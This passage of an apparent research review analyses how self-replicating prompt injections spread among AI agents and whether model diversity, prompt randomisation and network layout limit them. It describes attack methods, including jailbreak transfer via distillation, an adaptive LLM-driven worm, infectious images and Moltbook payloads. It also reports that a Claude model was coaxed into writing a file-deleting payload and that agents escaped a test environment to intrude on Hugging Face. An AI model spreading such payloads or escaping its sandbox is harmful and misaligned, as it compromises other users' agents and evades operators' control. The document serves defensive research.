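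Angell and colleagues then made models more similar to test whether similarity causes transfer. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). In three experiments, the student and teacher came from different families, such as a Qwen student with a Llama teacher. They trained the student on the teacher's answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with some of the student's own refusals to preserve its refusal behaviour. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to jailbreaks. Even so, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more effective on the teacher.

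Developers who train their models on a competitor's answers may unknowingly import its model's weaknesses, so two models with different names and architectures may fall to the same text. An attacker can also use distillation to imitate a closed model, develop attacks on the imitation, and send only the finished attack to the real one. The experiments used jailbreaks, not injections that spread, but a self-replicating payload with a harmful goal usually has to work as a jailbreak too.

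Different models also seem to associate spreading messages with similar themes. The payloads that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved repeatedly used themes such as protocols, continuity and resonance, whatever belief they promoted. Most other models they tried also produced these themes when asked to write such payloads. In both Gemma and Qwen, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to the themes, and strengthening it made each model contact other agents more often. Payloads stripped of the themes often spread less well, particularly when the content was harmful, though some still worked. This is modest evidence that one style of writing can make several models more likely to spread a message.

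### Influence without an instruction

An injection normally contains an instruction that a person could recognise. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied a subtler effect called subliminal prompting, which biases a model towards a concept through words unrelated to it in meaning. They biased one agent in a network of six. The bias weakened as it spread but persisted throughout the network in both layouts they tested.

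A payload with no explicit instruction to spread is harder to filter because its messages look harmless. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that such an attack might even work on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Whether diversity would help depends on where the link between the words and the concept comes from. If it is an accident of how one base model was trained, an agent built on another base model would not react, and mixing models could be more effective here than against readable instructions. If the link comes from patterns in text that all developers train on, the bias would cross between base models. An experiment can separate these explanations only if its agents have different base models. A bias that fades with each agent is less dangerous than a payload that arrives intact, because a worm can keep spreading only if the tenth agent passes it on about as reliably as the first.

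### Attacks written for each target

A payload can change as it spreads, without anyone planning it. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran four action payloads through chains of 20 hops, with 20 encounters at each hop, and cleared everything except the file that described each agent's character. All four survived, and some versions from the end of the chains spread better than the originals when tested in 50 new encounters each. One successful change softened an order into a suggestion, and another credited the text to a named agent, which made it look more legitimate. Unplanned changes could in principle also help a payload cross between models, but they arise slowly, and a payload that cannot cross at all has no chance to improve.

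An attacker who writes a new attack for each target is a more serious threat to diversity as a defence. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* tested this against ordinary software. Its worm carries an open language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. When the worm takes over a computer with a suitable processor, it installs another copy of the model there. Infected machines without such a processor send their prompts to machines that have a copy. If an attack on a new target fails, the worm revises its plan.

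The researchers released the worm in a network of 33 varied hosts, including Linux servers, Windows machines and internet-connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations. The worm also read public security notices while it ran, which let it exploit three weaknesses disclosed after its model's training ended.

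Variety among the hosts hindered this worm much less than it would have hindered a worm with a single fixed exploit. However, the researchers had given the hosts common, real weaknesses, so the experiment shows that the worm could adapt to different defects, not that it could break into any computer. The worm also attacked software and passwords, not the prompts of AI agents, so the 62% does not measure how often an injection would cross between models.

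If an attacker can find a working injection for each configuration with the same probability v, R is kv whether the population is uniform, randomly mixed or fully coloured. Differences between neighbours then have no effect on R, and an operator can lower it only by making every agent harder to attack or reducing its contacts. A model still blocks the path if the attacker can find no payload for it, but that protection comes from its resistance rather than from its being different.

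Writing new injections as the attack spreads would be harder in some respects than finding new exploits. The worm could scan a host, read its error messages and try again. An assistant that ignores an email may not reply, so the attacker learns little from a failure. Repeated attempts also make discovery more likely. An infected agent may also refuse to write the next attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 to write their payloads because Claude models declined. They later got Claude Opus 4.6 to help after a few preparatory messages, and it found a file-deleting payload for Haiku 4.5 that their earlier method had missed.

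For well-known models, though, an attacker has little reason to develop new injections during the outbreak. The searches in *Share-Borne AI Virus* took few resources, and an attacker can do all of that work in advance on their own copies of the agents. The worm then only has to identify the next agent's model and choose a payload from a list, or send every payload at once. The worm has to adapt during the outbreak when the attacker can't test injections beforehand, for example because an operator has changed its agents' prompts, tools or training in ways that outsiders can't see.

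## Experiments that mix models or vary prompts

A direct test of diversity would give neighbouring agents different models, release a self-replicating injection, and compare the outbreak with one in a uniform population. The closest experiments each leave out part of this. In one, an infectious image spreads through a population with two models. In two others, wrong answers or false claims spread instead of injections. A fourth varies the prompt around a single model and does not involve spread.

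### An infectious image among two models

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents that chat in random pairs. The agents' models read images as well as text, and each agent keeps an album of recent images. In every round, half of the agents ask a question and the other half answer. The asking agent writes a short plan, uses a memory search to pick the image that best fits it, and asks its partner about that image. The partner then saves the image in its own album.

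The payload was a picture with small alterations, either across all its pixels or in a thin border. An optimisation procedure looked for alterations that would make the memory search choose this picture regardless of the plan, and make both agents produce a harmful text chosen in advance. The picture started in one agent's album and infected nearly all of the 256 agents within 24 rounds.

In the mixed experiment, half of the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran InstructBLIP. Gu and colleagues optimised the picture against both models, and by the end it had infected almost all the agents on each. The result shows that mixing two models doesn't stop an attacker who has prepared for both, but it doesn't show how far a picture optimised against only one would have spread.

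Such a picture might still have spread far, because the partner's software saves it regardless of how the partner's model responds. Whether an agent passes it on depends mainly on the memory search, which used an encoder called CLIP. In some runs with weaker pictures, agents stopped producing the harmful text while the picture kept spreading quickly. To block the spread, an operator would have to vary the encoder as well as the model, as the mixed population in *Cowpox* did.

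By a rough calculation, diversity would have had to cut R about tenfold to stop the spread. Each album holds ten images and discards the oldest first. An agent receives a new image in about half of the rounds, so it keeps the infectious one for about 20 rounds and shows it to about ten partners. If every showing infects a clean agent, R starts at about 10. Two equally common configurations with a perfect barrier between them would only halve that to about 5, and colouring can't improve on this because any two agents may meet. With albums of two images, R would start at about 2, and the same two configurations would bring it down to the threshold of 1.

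Gu and colleagues tested smaller albums in uniform populations. With one type of picture, 78% of agents produced the harmful text in round 16 when albums held ten images, compared with 54% when they held two. The smaller album only delayed the outbreak, and the share passed 90% about five rounds later than with the larger album.

The agents' prompts also varied, giving each agent its own name, gender and personality. The attackers optimised the picture on conversations from one group before releasing it into another with unfamiliar characters. In some runs, the prompts encouraged agents to play their roles, which made the conversations more varied. The picture then took about 17 rounds to reach 90% of agents, compared with 15 when conversations were brief and similar. It reached over 99% by round 24 in both cases. In the more varied conversations, the attack sometimes failed, but only when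 the alterations to the picture were very slight.

These results apply to optimised pictures on two small models from 2023. Gu and colleagues also tried ordinary injections, written as text or as words inside an image, and neither kind infected any agent. Mixing models would probably hinder a text injection, which spreads only if each model copies it, more than a picture that the software copies exactly.

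Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) later used the same kind of simulation to test a defence in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*. They ran all the agents in each population on one model because they expected this to help the infection spread and so make the test harder. The expectation is reasonable, but the mixed run in *Agent Smith* gives it little support, since the picture infected almost every agent there too.

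### A malicious participant in a debate

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) studied how wrong answers spread between different models. Three agents answer a maths or science question separately, read one another's answers, and revise their own over five rounds. The malicious participant is prompted to commit to a particular wrong answer, usually a slightly altered version of the correct number, and to defend it briefly without showing doubt. No agent is told to pass the answer on.

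The researchers started with panels of three copies of one model. They then replaced one copy with an honest or malicious agent running a different model. The table gives the final accuracy of the honest agents running the original model.

| Original model and questions | Three copies | Honest replacement | Malicious replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard maths | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
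| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, school arithmetic | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

The larger Llama agents began at about 44% accuracy in all three panels, so the honest replacement raised their accuracy by persuading them to correct mistakes. The replacement, gpt-oss-120b, is probably much better at maths than Llama. The gain may be due more to that ability than to its being a different model, and no panel included a stronger Llama model to separate the two explanations.

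Nilayam and colleagues mainly report a different measure, the share of changed answers that end up wrong. For the larger Llama, this was 89% with three copies, 35% with the honest replacement and 90% with the malicious one. This measure understates the harm the malicious agent did compared with the original panel, because it also made the honest agents change their answers much more often. Harmful changes rose from 11% to 40% of all occasions on which an agent could have changed its answer.

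The choice of measure also affects their advice on when to add a dissimilar model. They calculate the probability of malice at which the replacement stops being worthwhile by dividing the gain from an honest replacement by the sum of that gain and the loss from a malicious one. Using the share of harmful changes, they get 98%, 88% and 77% for the three rows of the table. Using final accuracy instead gives about 59%, 96% and 34%. An operator who cares about correct answers should therefore be much warier of adding an unknown model to the weak Llama panel than their figures suggest.

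In a second comparison, the panel already contained a malicious copy of the original model, and the researchers replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b agent. They counted how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on questions that both had first answered correctly. This happened on 30.8% of these questions with two honest Llamas and on 6.1% after the replacement. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 9.1% to 5.4% on maths and from 7.3% to 2.6% on science.

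Part of the improvement comes from counting the new agent among the honest ones. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, so the rate would fall even if the remaining original agent were as easily misled as before. This can't fully explain the Llama result. At least one of the two Llamas went wrong on 30.8% of questions, so they averaged at least 15.4% each, whereas the Llama in the mixed panel went wrong on at most 6.1%. For GPT-4.1 on maths, the same reasoning gives an error rate per agent of at least 4.5% before and at most 5.4% after, so the change in who was counted could account for all of the improvement.

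Honest peers helped in these debates by supplying better answers rather than by blocking wrong ones, which passed easily between models. After the first exchange, the honest Llamas' accuracy was 34% with a malicious gpt-oss-120b agent and 41% with a malicious Llama. The two analyses selected questions differently, so the gap may mean little, but there is no sign that Llama resisted a different model better than a copy of itself. This kind of correction by peers has no close counterpart in the spread of injections. An agent that has stored a payload keeps it even if a neighbour is clean, unless the neighbour notices the problem and warns it.

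### False claims in uniform and mixed groups

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) directly compared uniform and mixed groups, using false factual claims. Groups of six agents answered 1,317 questions and read one another's responses over five rounds. Three groups each used a single model, and the fourth had two agents on each of the three models. Jamshidi ran every group with and without an added control system.

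| Group of six agents | R without control | R with control |
|---|---|---|
| All GPT-5.3 | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| All DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All Qwen3.8-Max | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Two of each | 1.08 | 0.81 |

Without the control, R in the mixed group was close to 1.05, the average of the three uniform groups, so mixing itself had little effect. Switching to the mixture would help an operator who had been using only GPT-5.3, but it would raise R from below 1 to above 1 for an operator who had been using only DeepSeek. The mixed group's accuracy and rate of false claims were also near the averages of the uniform groups.

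The fall in R from 1.08 to 0.81 in the mixed group was due to the control, which lowered R by 23–25% in every group. The control uses an external checker to judge each claim, gives less weight to agents that have made more false claims, and switches off any agent whose rate of false claims passes a limit. Jamshidi also attributes the improvement to the control and not to model diversity. An equivalent control for prompt injections would need to detect payloads, which is a different task from checking facts.

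Jamshidi calculates these values of R from probabilities, not from counts of agents that adopted a claim from a neighbour. The probability of adoption for each pair of agents depends on the sender's confidence, the disagreement between the two agents, and their positions in the network. R is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, divided by the number of agents. The formula has no separate term for how easily the recipient's model is misled, so it could miss a barrier created by a resistant model. Two tables of results also give different values of R for groups that nobody attacked (0.34 and 0.04), so a difference of a few hundredths between groups means little.

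The mixed group also could not test colouring if all six agents read each other's responses, because each would have a neighbour running the same model.

### Changing the prompt around one model

An operator with only one suitable model can still vary how the harness presents text to it. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* does this with a method called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling. Many harnesses place separators, such as a pair of brackets, around outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the separators can include the closing one in a message, so that whatever follows appears to come from the developer. The method changes the separators for every request:

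1. The harness picks a pair of separators at random from a prepared list.
2. It places the incoming text between them.
3. It picks a system prompt at random from a set of templates.
4. It writes the chosen separators into the template, so that the model knows where the outside text begins and ends.
5. It joins the two parts and sends them to the model.

The researchers began with 100 separators and tested them against 20 strong attacks. They kept those that let through fewer than 20% of the attacks. A language model then wrote variations on the best of these, which produced 84 improved pairs. Long rows of ordinary keyboard symbols with explicit labels for the beginning and end worked best. Emoji worked badly, probably because the model treated them as decoration.

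In the main test, an agent summarised text containing one of 1,200 attacks, which covered 12 known techniques. The agent resisted 98% of attacks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 96% with DeepSeek-V3 and 92% with Llama 3. Success rates varied by technique, and attacks that asked the model to play a role succeeded 33% of the time on Llama 3. If a self-replicating attack of this kind succeeded at that rate against every agent that read it, and each infected agent passed it to five uninfected agents, R would be about 1.7 even with the defence.

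The test also provides little evidence about randomisation itself. It used attacks from earlier research and new variations on them, none of which were adapted to the separators in use. A fixed separator of the same quality would probably have stopped most of them too, because in the development tests each improved pair on its own let through an average of 5% or less of the strong attacks. Randomisation should matter most against an attacker who learns the separators and adapts to them, but the researchers left adaptive attacks and systems with several agents to future work.

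They did analyse the chance of success for an attacker who knows the whole list. If the list has n pairs, and an attack with the wrong separator works with probability p, the chance of success is

1/n + (1 − 1/n)p.

With 100 separator pairs and p = 5%, an attacker who has the list succeeds 5.95% of the time. Without the list, the attacker loses the 1% chance of guessing the right pair and succeeds 4.95% of the time, so keeping the list secret lowers the success rate by only one percentage point. Most of the remaining risk comes from the model obeying instructions even when they are correctly enclosed in the separators.

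The formula allows only one guess per message. An attacker who knew the list of separators could include many closing separators in one message, unless the harness removed them from incoming text or generated new ones for each request. An attacker could also send repeated messages. If attempts were independent, ten messages, each with a 5.95% chance of success, would give a 46% chance of at least one success.

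The wording of the system prompt had a much larger effect than this secret. The researchers compared five templates on GPT-3.5, using the same list of separators. The best, which stated where the user's text was and told the model to ignore instructions there, let through 21% of attacks. The worst, written in the style of an emergency alert, let through 95%. Choosing among all five at random would let through about 47% on average, more than twice as many as using the best template every time. The main test used the best template, and only 1.8% of attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded, which shows how much such figures depend on the separators and attacks used.

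### Secrets that leak and variants that run together

Operating systems have long used a similar defence against conventional exploits. Address space layout randomisation places the parts of a program at different memory locations each time it starts. An exploit that relies on a fixed location then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. But if another defect lets the attacker learn one location, the attacker can often work out the others and adjust the exploit to work until the program restarts with a new layout.

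A leak weakens Polymorphic Prompt Assembling less because it chooses the separators again for every request. An infected agent might reveal the separators in its prompt, but they would probably be wrong for the next agent. However, a wrong separator still leaves the attacker some chance, whereas a wrong memory location usually makes an exploit fail. Separators only mark where outside text begins and ends, and the model can ignore them.

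N-variant systems don't need a secret. They run two or more versions of a program on the same input and stop if the versions behave differently. One version might use only the lower half of the available memory addresses and the other only the upper half. An exploit containing a fixed address can then work on at most one of them, even if the attacker knows how both are arranged.

An agent could use the same idea by giving each email to two models and carrying out an action only if both request it. This puts the diversity inside each agent, so it could lower R even if all the agents used the same pair of models. Shared weaknesses would reduce the benefit. If attacks succeed 20% of the time on each model, they would succeed on both 4% of the time if the successes were independent, but about 11% of the time if one payload in ten worked on every model, as in the earlier example. Even without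 an attack, models choose different actions on many tasks, so the harness would need to tolerate some disagreement without letting attacks through.

Ma and colleagues tested a defence against infectious pictures that runs variants of a prompt on a single agent. Before a real conversation, the agent simulates several conversations with itself in different personas. A clean agent varies its images and text with the persona, while an infected one keeps picking the same picture. The software flags an agent if the variety of both its images and its text falls below levels measured in clean populations. It then deletes the newest image, or searches the agent's album by repeatedly dividing it in half and testing each part.

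In populations of 128 agents, the original attack eventually infected every agent without this defence, but never more than 5.5% with it. In two sets of tests, the check wrongly flagged 6.7% of clean cases. A picture designed to be retrieved in only some of the memory searches might escape the check, but it would also spread more slowly.

### Which differences matter most

No experiment in this section varied the model family, version, system prompt and harness against the same payload, so ranking them requires comparing different studies. Differences in the harness probably matter most, because the harness controls whether a payload reaches the model, stays in memory and travels onward. The attack image in *Agent Smith* depended more on the memory search than on the model that read the image. Zha and Wang found that whether a worm can exploit a saved file depends on where the harness inserts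 it in the prompt. Their worm spread across three harnesses, so different code alone doesn't protect agents. The harnesses have to differ at a step the payload needs.

Model family is the next thing to vary, because resistance differed widely between models in the public competitions. But the mixed run in *Agent Smith* shows that a second family may help little when the attacker can prepare for both. Two versions from the same family will probably help least, because attacks transferred especially well between related models.

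System prompts are harder to classify as a diversity defence because they can have a large effect even when every agent has the same one. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible to the beliefs and goals the researchers spread, and that a brief warning made agents almost immune. As with models, an operator who knows which prompt resists best should give it to every agent. Random differences in personality delayed the infectious picture by only about two rounds. Varying prompts is more promising where it hides a detail that the payload has to match, such as a separator. An operator can add this variation to every agent while keeping the best wording and the best model.

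## Experiments on which agents may communicate

An operator can also limit an injection's spread by changing which agents read each other's output. The network's layout determines how many configurations a full colouring needs and how far a payload can travel once it gets past one agent. Most experiments on layout have studied false answers or shared conventions instead of self-replicating injections, and nearly all used one model at a time. They are therefore better evidence about which positions in a network matter than about how well a mixture of models would protect the network.

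### Five layouts with one attacker

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged six GPT-4o-mini agents in five layouts. The agents judged whether 153 statements were true, then read their neighbours' answers and revised their own over ten turns. One agent, the attacker, had a system prompt that told it to give wrong answers and argue for them. The honest agents began at 93–95% accuracy, and the table shows their final accuracy. The last column comes from the paper's 2025 version.

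| Layout | Links | Configurations for a full colouring | Final accuracy, one attacker | Final accuracy, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 2 | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| Binary tree | 5 | 2 | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| "Star" | 10 | 4 | 66.8% | 57.0% |
| Fully connected | 15 | 6 | 80.4% | 58.5% |

With one attacker, accuracy in the star fell from 95.0% to 66.8%, a relative fall of 29.7%. Without an attacker, it fell by less than one percentage point.

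The "star" that Yu and colleagues tested was probably not a pure star, in which a hub's neighbours are not connected to each other. They report an efficiency score, based on the distances between agents, of 0.833. A pure star with five neighbours would score 0.667, but a hub whose five neighbours also form a ring would score 0.833. Ensuring that connected agents never share a configuration takes four configurations in that layout and two in a pure star.

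Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected networks are more vulnerable, but the fully connected group, which has the most links, came second with one attacker. A likely reason is that each honest agent in that group read four honest answers alongside the false one, while each outer agent in the star read only two. With two attackers, the fully connected group lost its advantage. Honest neighbours can't correct an injection as they can a false answer, so a fully connected group is probably much worse against injections than this result suggests.

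The 2024 version also claims that networks are safer when agents are further from the attacker on average. One piece of evidence is that an agent was about ten percentage points less accurate in the ring, where it sat next to the attacker, than in the chain, where it sat at the opposite end. But the two layouts differ in other ways, and the measure Yu and colleagues cite in support counts shortest paths through the attacker, not distance. In the 2025 version, they moved the attacker within three layouts and tested the agents on commonsense questions. Moving it from the centre of the star to the edge raised final accuracy only from 53.5% to 55.5%. Moving it from the end of the chain to the second position brought it closer to the others on average, yet accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.5%. The evidence for the claim is weak, and the 2025 abstract no longer includes it.

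The choice of model mattered more than the layout. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test of true and false statements with Claude 3 Haiku, the chain was again the best layout and the star the worst, but final accuracy was only 28.6% in the chain and 9.4% in the star. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate in its worst layout than Haiku was in its best. The harness can matter as much. Xie and colleagues ran a star of five agents in two multi-agent frameworks, and the attack's final success rate was 42% in CrewAI and nearly 100% in LangGraph.

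Layout also matters only if the content can spread between agents. When the attacker defended crude stereotypes instead of false facts, the honest GPT-4o-mini agents rejected them at least 99.6% of the time in every layout.

### Who sees the earlier messages

Two networks can plan for agents to work in the same order but have different communication links, because a harness may show an agent more than the last message. Lee and Tiwari compared agents that saw the full message history with agents that saw only part of it. Their self-replicating injection succeeded about 20% less often with partial histories, where it couldn't spread past an agent that ignored it.

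A chain of five agents needs two configurations if each agent reads only the previous one's output, but five if each reads everything written before it. Lee and Tiwari used one model per chain, so an agent in the middle blocked the payload only when the attack happened to fail there. Partial histories should help more in a mixed chain, because an operator could put a model in the middle that reliably resists the payload.

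Papadopoulos and colleagues compared two layouts in their coding teams of six. In the first, the infected agent could write to all five others. In the second, it could write to only one agent, which could write to the rest. Few agents adopted the infected agent's belief in the second layout, usually because the agent in the middle didn't pass it on, although the attack succeeded in some trials.

The difference arose partly because the researchers had selected the payloads for spreading in the first layout, where the original agent could itself do most of the persuading. When they later selected payloads for surviving two hops in the paired encounters, some lasted for ten. A bottleneck therefore helps, but an attacker who expects one can prepare for it.

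### How many links a group needs

Removing links makes it harder for agents to catch mistakes, which they often do by reading each other's answers. Niu and colleagues worked out when a network can have enough links to be reliable but too few for a false claim to spread. In their model, each agent takes the majority view among its own answer and one from each neighbour. The answers are independent, and each is correct with probability p. The target accuracy then determines a minimum number of neighbours, k\*.

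The limit on spread depends on two other quantities. The first, q, is the probability that an agent exposed to a false claim adopts it. The second, τ, is how much an infected agent exposes each neighbour before it corrects itself. If every agent has k neighbours, R is qτk, so a network meets both requirements when

k\* ≤ k < 1/(qτ).

In their example with 32 agents, p is 65%, the target is 90%, and τ is 0.12. Each agent then needs at least 16 neighbours. If q is one-sixth, even a fully connected network keeps R below 1. If q is one-third, agents can have 16 to 24 neighbours. If q is two-thirds, R stays below 1 only if agents have at most 12 neighbours, so no network meets both requirements.

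Niu and colleagues also simulated 21,000 outbreaks and counted those that reached at least seven agents. With q at one-third, this happened 4.6% of the time when agents had 16 neighbours and 19.6% when they had 30. With q at two-thirds, the rates were 26.6% and 58.4%.

Diversity could make an otherwise impossible network possible by lowering q. If differences between neighbours halved q from two-thirds to one-third, R with 16 neighbours would fall from 1.28 to 0.64. Two configurations would be enough for a full colouring if the operator split the agents into two groups of 16 and had each agent read only the other group. But all 16 neighbours of an agent would run the same model and tend to make the same mistakes, whereas the reliability calculation assumes independent answers. An operator who wants both reliability and a lower R therefore needs neighbours that differ from each other as well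 as from the agent that reads them.

Their experiment with six copies of grok-4.3 also shows when resistant agents can shield others. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, while the false claim had a stated reliability of 80%. The model always followed the more reliable source, so these figures determined which agents would believe the claim, and the results do not measure how gullible the model is. On average, a third of the agents that started without the claim were susceptible, meaning they would believe it if they saw it. When each agent had four or five neighbours, all the susceptible agents eventually adopted the claim. In the ring, only 20% of the agents that started without the claim adopted it, because resistant agents cut off some of the susceptible ones. Colouring relies on the same shielding, which disappeared in this experiment once there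 were enough routes around the resistant agents.

### Attackers with many contacts

In many real networks, a few agents, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. Jamshidi calculated an R of 0.86 for false claims in a ring, where the average outbreak reached 2.1 agents, and 1.21 in a network with hubs, where it reached 5.6.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied hubs on a much larger scale with a simple coordination game. Two agents each choose one of two words and score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five games. Calling a live model for every choice would have been too expensive, so the researchers used tables of how likely a model is to choose each word given each possible memory. The tables covered Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and each population used one of these models.

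One experiment tested how easily attackers could overturn a convention. Populations of 10,000 agents started with every agent using the same word, and some agents were then made to always choose the other word. The experiment measured the smallest share of these committed agents that converted the population in half of 200 runs. In a network with large hubs, the median share was 2.6% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 34.9% when they had the fewest links. In a network with links spread more evenly, the corresponding shares were 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%.

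The number of connections that the committed agents have seems to explain most of this. In the network with large hubs, the best-connected 2.5% of agents, the least-connected 35%, and a random 16% (on average) each have about 16% of all the connections. An attacker therefore seems to need about a sixth of the connections, wherever the committed agents are in the network. This is a rough calculation from medians across models and word pairs.

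Some results depended on the model. Committed agents placed at random had to make up 28.8% of a fully connected Phi-4 population to overturn its preferred word, but only 12.8% when each agent had four links. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with thresholds of 23.7% when fully connected and 30.7% with four links. Some Llama conventions collapsed without any committed agents. Full connection protected some models, but this probably doesn't apply to injections, because an agent may obey an injection the first time it reads it, whereas changing a convention takes repeated contact.

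### Where to put the most resistant configuration

Passaro and colleagues placed attackers rather than resistant agents at hubs, but hubs should be good places for defence too. In the earlier star, with one coordinator as the hub and 30 workers, two colours are enough to colour the network, but every message between workers passes through the hub. Suppose a payload infects configuration A with probability 0.8 and the more resistant configuration B with probability 0.05, whoever sends it. If one worker is already infected, the average number of other workers the payload infects is 29 times the hub's probability of infection times the workers' average probability of infection.

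| Hub | Workers | Other workers infected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A | All A | 18.6 |
| A | Half A, half B | 9.9 |
| A | All B | 1.2 |
| B | All A | 1.2 |
| B | Half A, half B | 0.6 |

One resistant hub prevents as much spread as 30 resistant workers. Dividing A and B evenly across the whole star, with an equal chance of either at the hub, gives an average of 5.2. The operator should therefore put B at the hub first, then put any further B agents where outside text enters.

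The two full colourings have the same average number of infected workers but different risks. With B at the hub, the payload gets through only 5% of the time, but then infects about 23 other workers. With A at the hub, it takes over the coordinator 80% of the time and then infects one or two other workers. Having A at the hub may be worse if the coordinator has access to everyone's data.

If agents can be reinfected after cleaning, the theorem of Niu and colleagues gives the same R for both colourings. Assuming that an infected agent exposes each contact once before it recovers, R is √(30 × 0.8 × 0.05), or about 1.1, compared with 4.4 if every agent runs A. Because R is still slightly above 1, making only the hub resistant would not quite keep the infection from persisting.

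The calculated advantage of a resistant hub shrinks if the attacker can try repeatedly. As coordinator, the hub reads messages from every worker, so it may receive more versions of a payload than any other agent. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of infecting the hub, 14 attempts would more likely than not infect it. Even a hub that resisted a payload would pass it to every worker if it quoted the payload in its instructions to them.

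An attacker may also write a payload for B, and the competition results suggest that it would often work on weaker models. If it infects B half the time and A 80% of the time, the average with a B hub and A workers rises to 11.6. Dividing the workers among three configurations would cut this to about four if the payload worked on only one of the three. Colouring lets all the workers share a configuration because they are not linked to each other, but using the fewest colours loses the extra protection of dividing them.

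The advantage of protecting hubs is even larger in the earlier example of 100 randomly connected agents, ten with 20 links and 90 with two. If d is an agent's number of links and s its probability of infection, then

R = Σ s·d(d − 1) / Σ d,

where both sums cover all agents. With A everywhere, R is 8.4. Giving B to 50 agents at random lowers R to 4.5, while giving it to only the ten hubs lowers it to 0.88. But the margin is small. If the payload infects the hubs with a probability above about 6%, R exceeds 1 again, and at 50% it is 5.4. An operator would probably also need to reduce the hubs' links, or divide them among several models that resist about equally well.

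### Links that the plan leaves out

A colouring depends on a map of which agents can communicate, and shared files are easy to leave out of that map. In the coding teams that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, the agents that started clean sent messages and also shared one set of files. Some infected agents wrote the belief into those files, and one wrote a program to insert it at the top of every file in a folder.

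Zha and Wang found that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one in these systems, because reading can bring a payload into the prompt. The operator therefore has to map which agents read each file, not only which agents write to each other. A shared channel, like those in *AgentWorm*, creates many links because every agent that reads it becomes a contact.

A fixed colouring is less useful when agents' contacts change, even if the operator sees every message. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated towns, any two agents could eventually meet. The infection took about 11 turns to reach all 50 agents in the largest town, little more than twice as long as in the ten-agent town.

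Passaro and colleagues tested an extreme case by reshuffling all links before every game without changing how many links each agent had. When every agent had the same number of links, the network behaved like a fully connected one, however small that number was. If contacts between AI agents changed this freely, colouring would protect them no better than assigning the same configurations at random.

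## Observations of deployed agent networks

The experiments so far were designed to study spread, so they can't show how often injections spread between agents in ordinary use. An injection posted where agents will read it is only an attempt. If an agent stores it or acts on it, that agent is infected. The injection is a worm only if the infected agent infects a second, and the second a third, without further help from the attacker.

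Single infections of commercial agents do happen. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes three flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, that let attackers use a poisoned sales form to take over agents and steal customer records. Salesforce had fixed all three by 19 August 2026. Cross also mentions the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by agents from an OpenAI evaluation, but attributes it to the agents escaping their test environment, not to outside text steering them.

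### Attempted worms on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network that had tens of thousands of AI agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched an archive of its posts up to 18 March 2026 for payloads that asked agents to pass them on. They first removed posts about a token that spammers were promoting, which cut the archive from 1.4 million posts to 0.7 million. A keyword search then narrowed these to about 35,000 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of the candidates, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a self-replicating payload.

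To see whether any attempt had worked, the researchers looked for other posts that repeated its links, unusual names or ten-word sequences, or that closely resembled it overall. They found groups of similar posts, but in each group one or a few accounts had written most of them.

The most prominent payload promoted a section of the site called m/askmoltys. It contained instructions for agents to post there, copy the full invitation into all their future posts, and save this rule in memory. Seven accounts, probably run by one person, posted it at regular intervals. Some other agents followed the instructions, so the payload made at least one hop. When the seven accounts stopped, the other agents soon stopped too.

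Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the payload travelled one hop at most, but the timeline supports a slightly weaker claim. While the seven accounts were active, an agent could have copied the invitation from another convert rather than from one of those accounts, and the posts alone don't show which. But the payload clearly couldn't sustain itself, so its R was below 1. The converts also stopped posting, even though the payload included an instruction to continue indefinitely, which suggests that few of them had stored the instruction or still followed it.

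A less clear case involved posts about a mock religion called Crustafarianism, which urged agents to recruit others and to run an installation command that overwrote the agent's personality file. A single agent wrote most of these posts, but other agents kept posting for a while after it slowed down. Other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing the installation command. The religion was also popular among people, so some of the later activity may have come from owners who told their agents to join.

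### Why the payloads stopped

Moltbook's agents belong to many owners and probably run many different models, so diversity could explain why nothing spread further. This can't be checked directly, because Papadopoulos and colleagues did not break the posts down by model. Their own experiments suggest that payloads can fail to spread on a forum even without diversity. They built a local copy of Moltbook and tried to develop payloads that would spread through its posts, using the methods that had worked for direct messages. They tested one model at a time, and all the payloads that relied on text alone still failed. The only moderate success was the payload described earlier, whose installation script did the copying.

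They attribute the failures to agents being more suspicious of social network posts than of direct messages, and to unrelated posts diluting the payload. Even when a post infected one agent, that agent's own posts carried too little of the payload to infect other agents.

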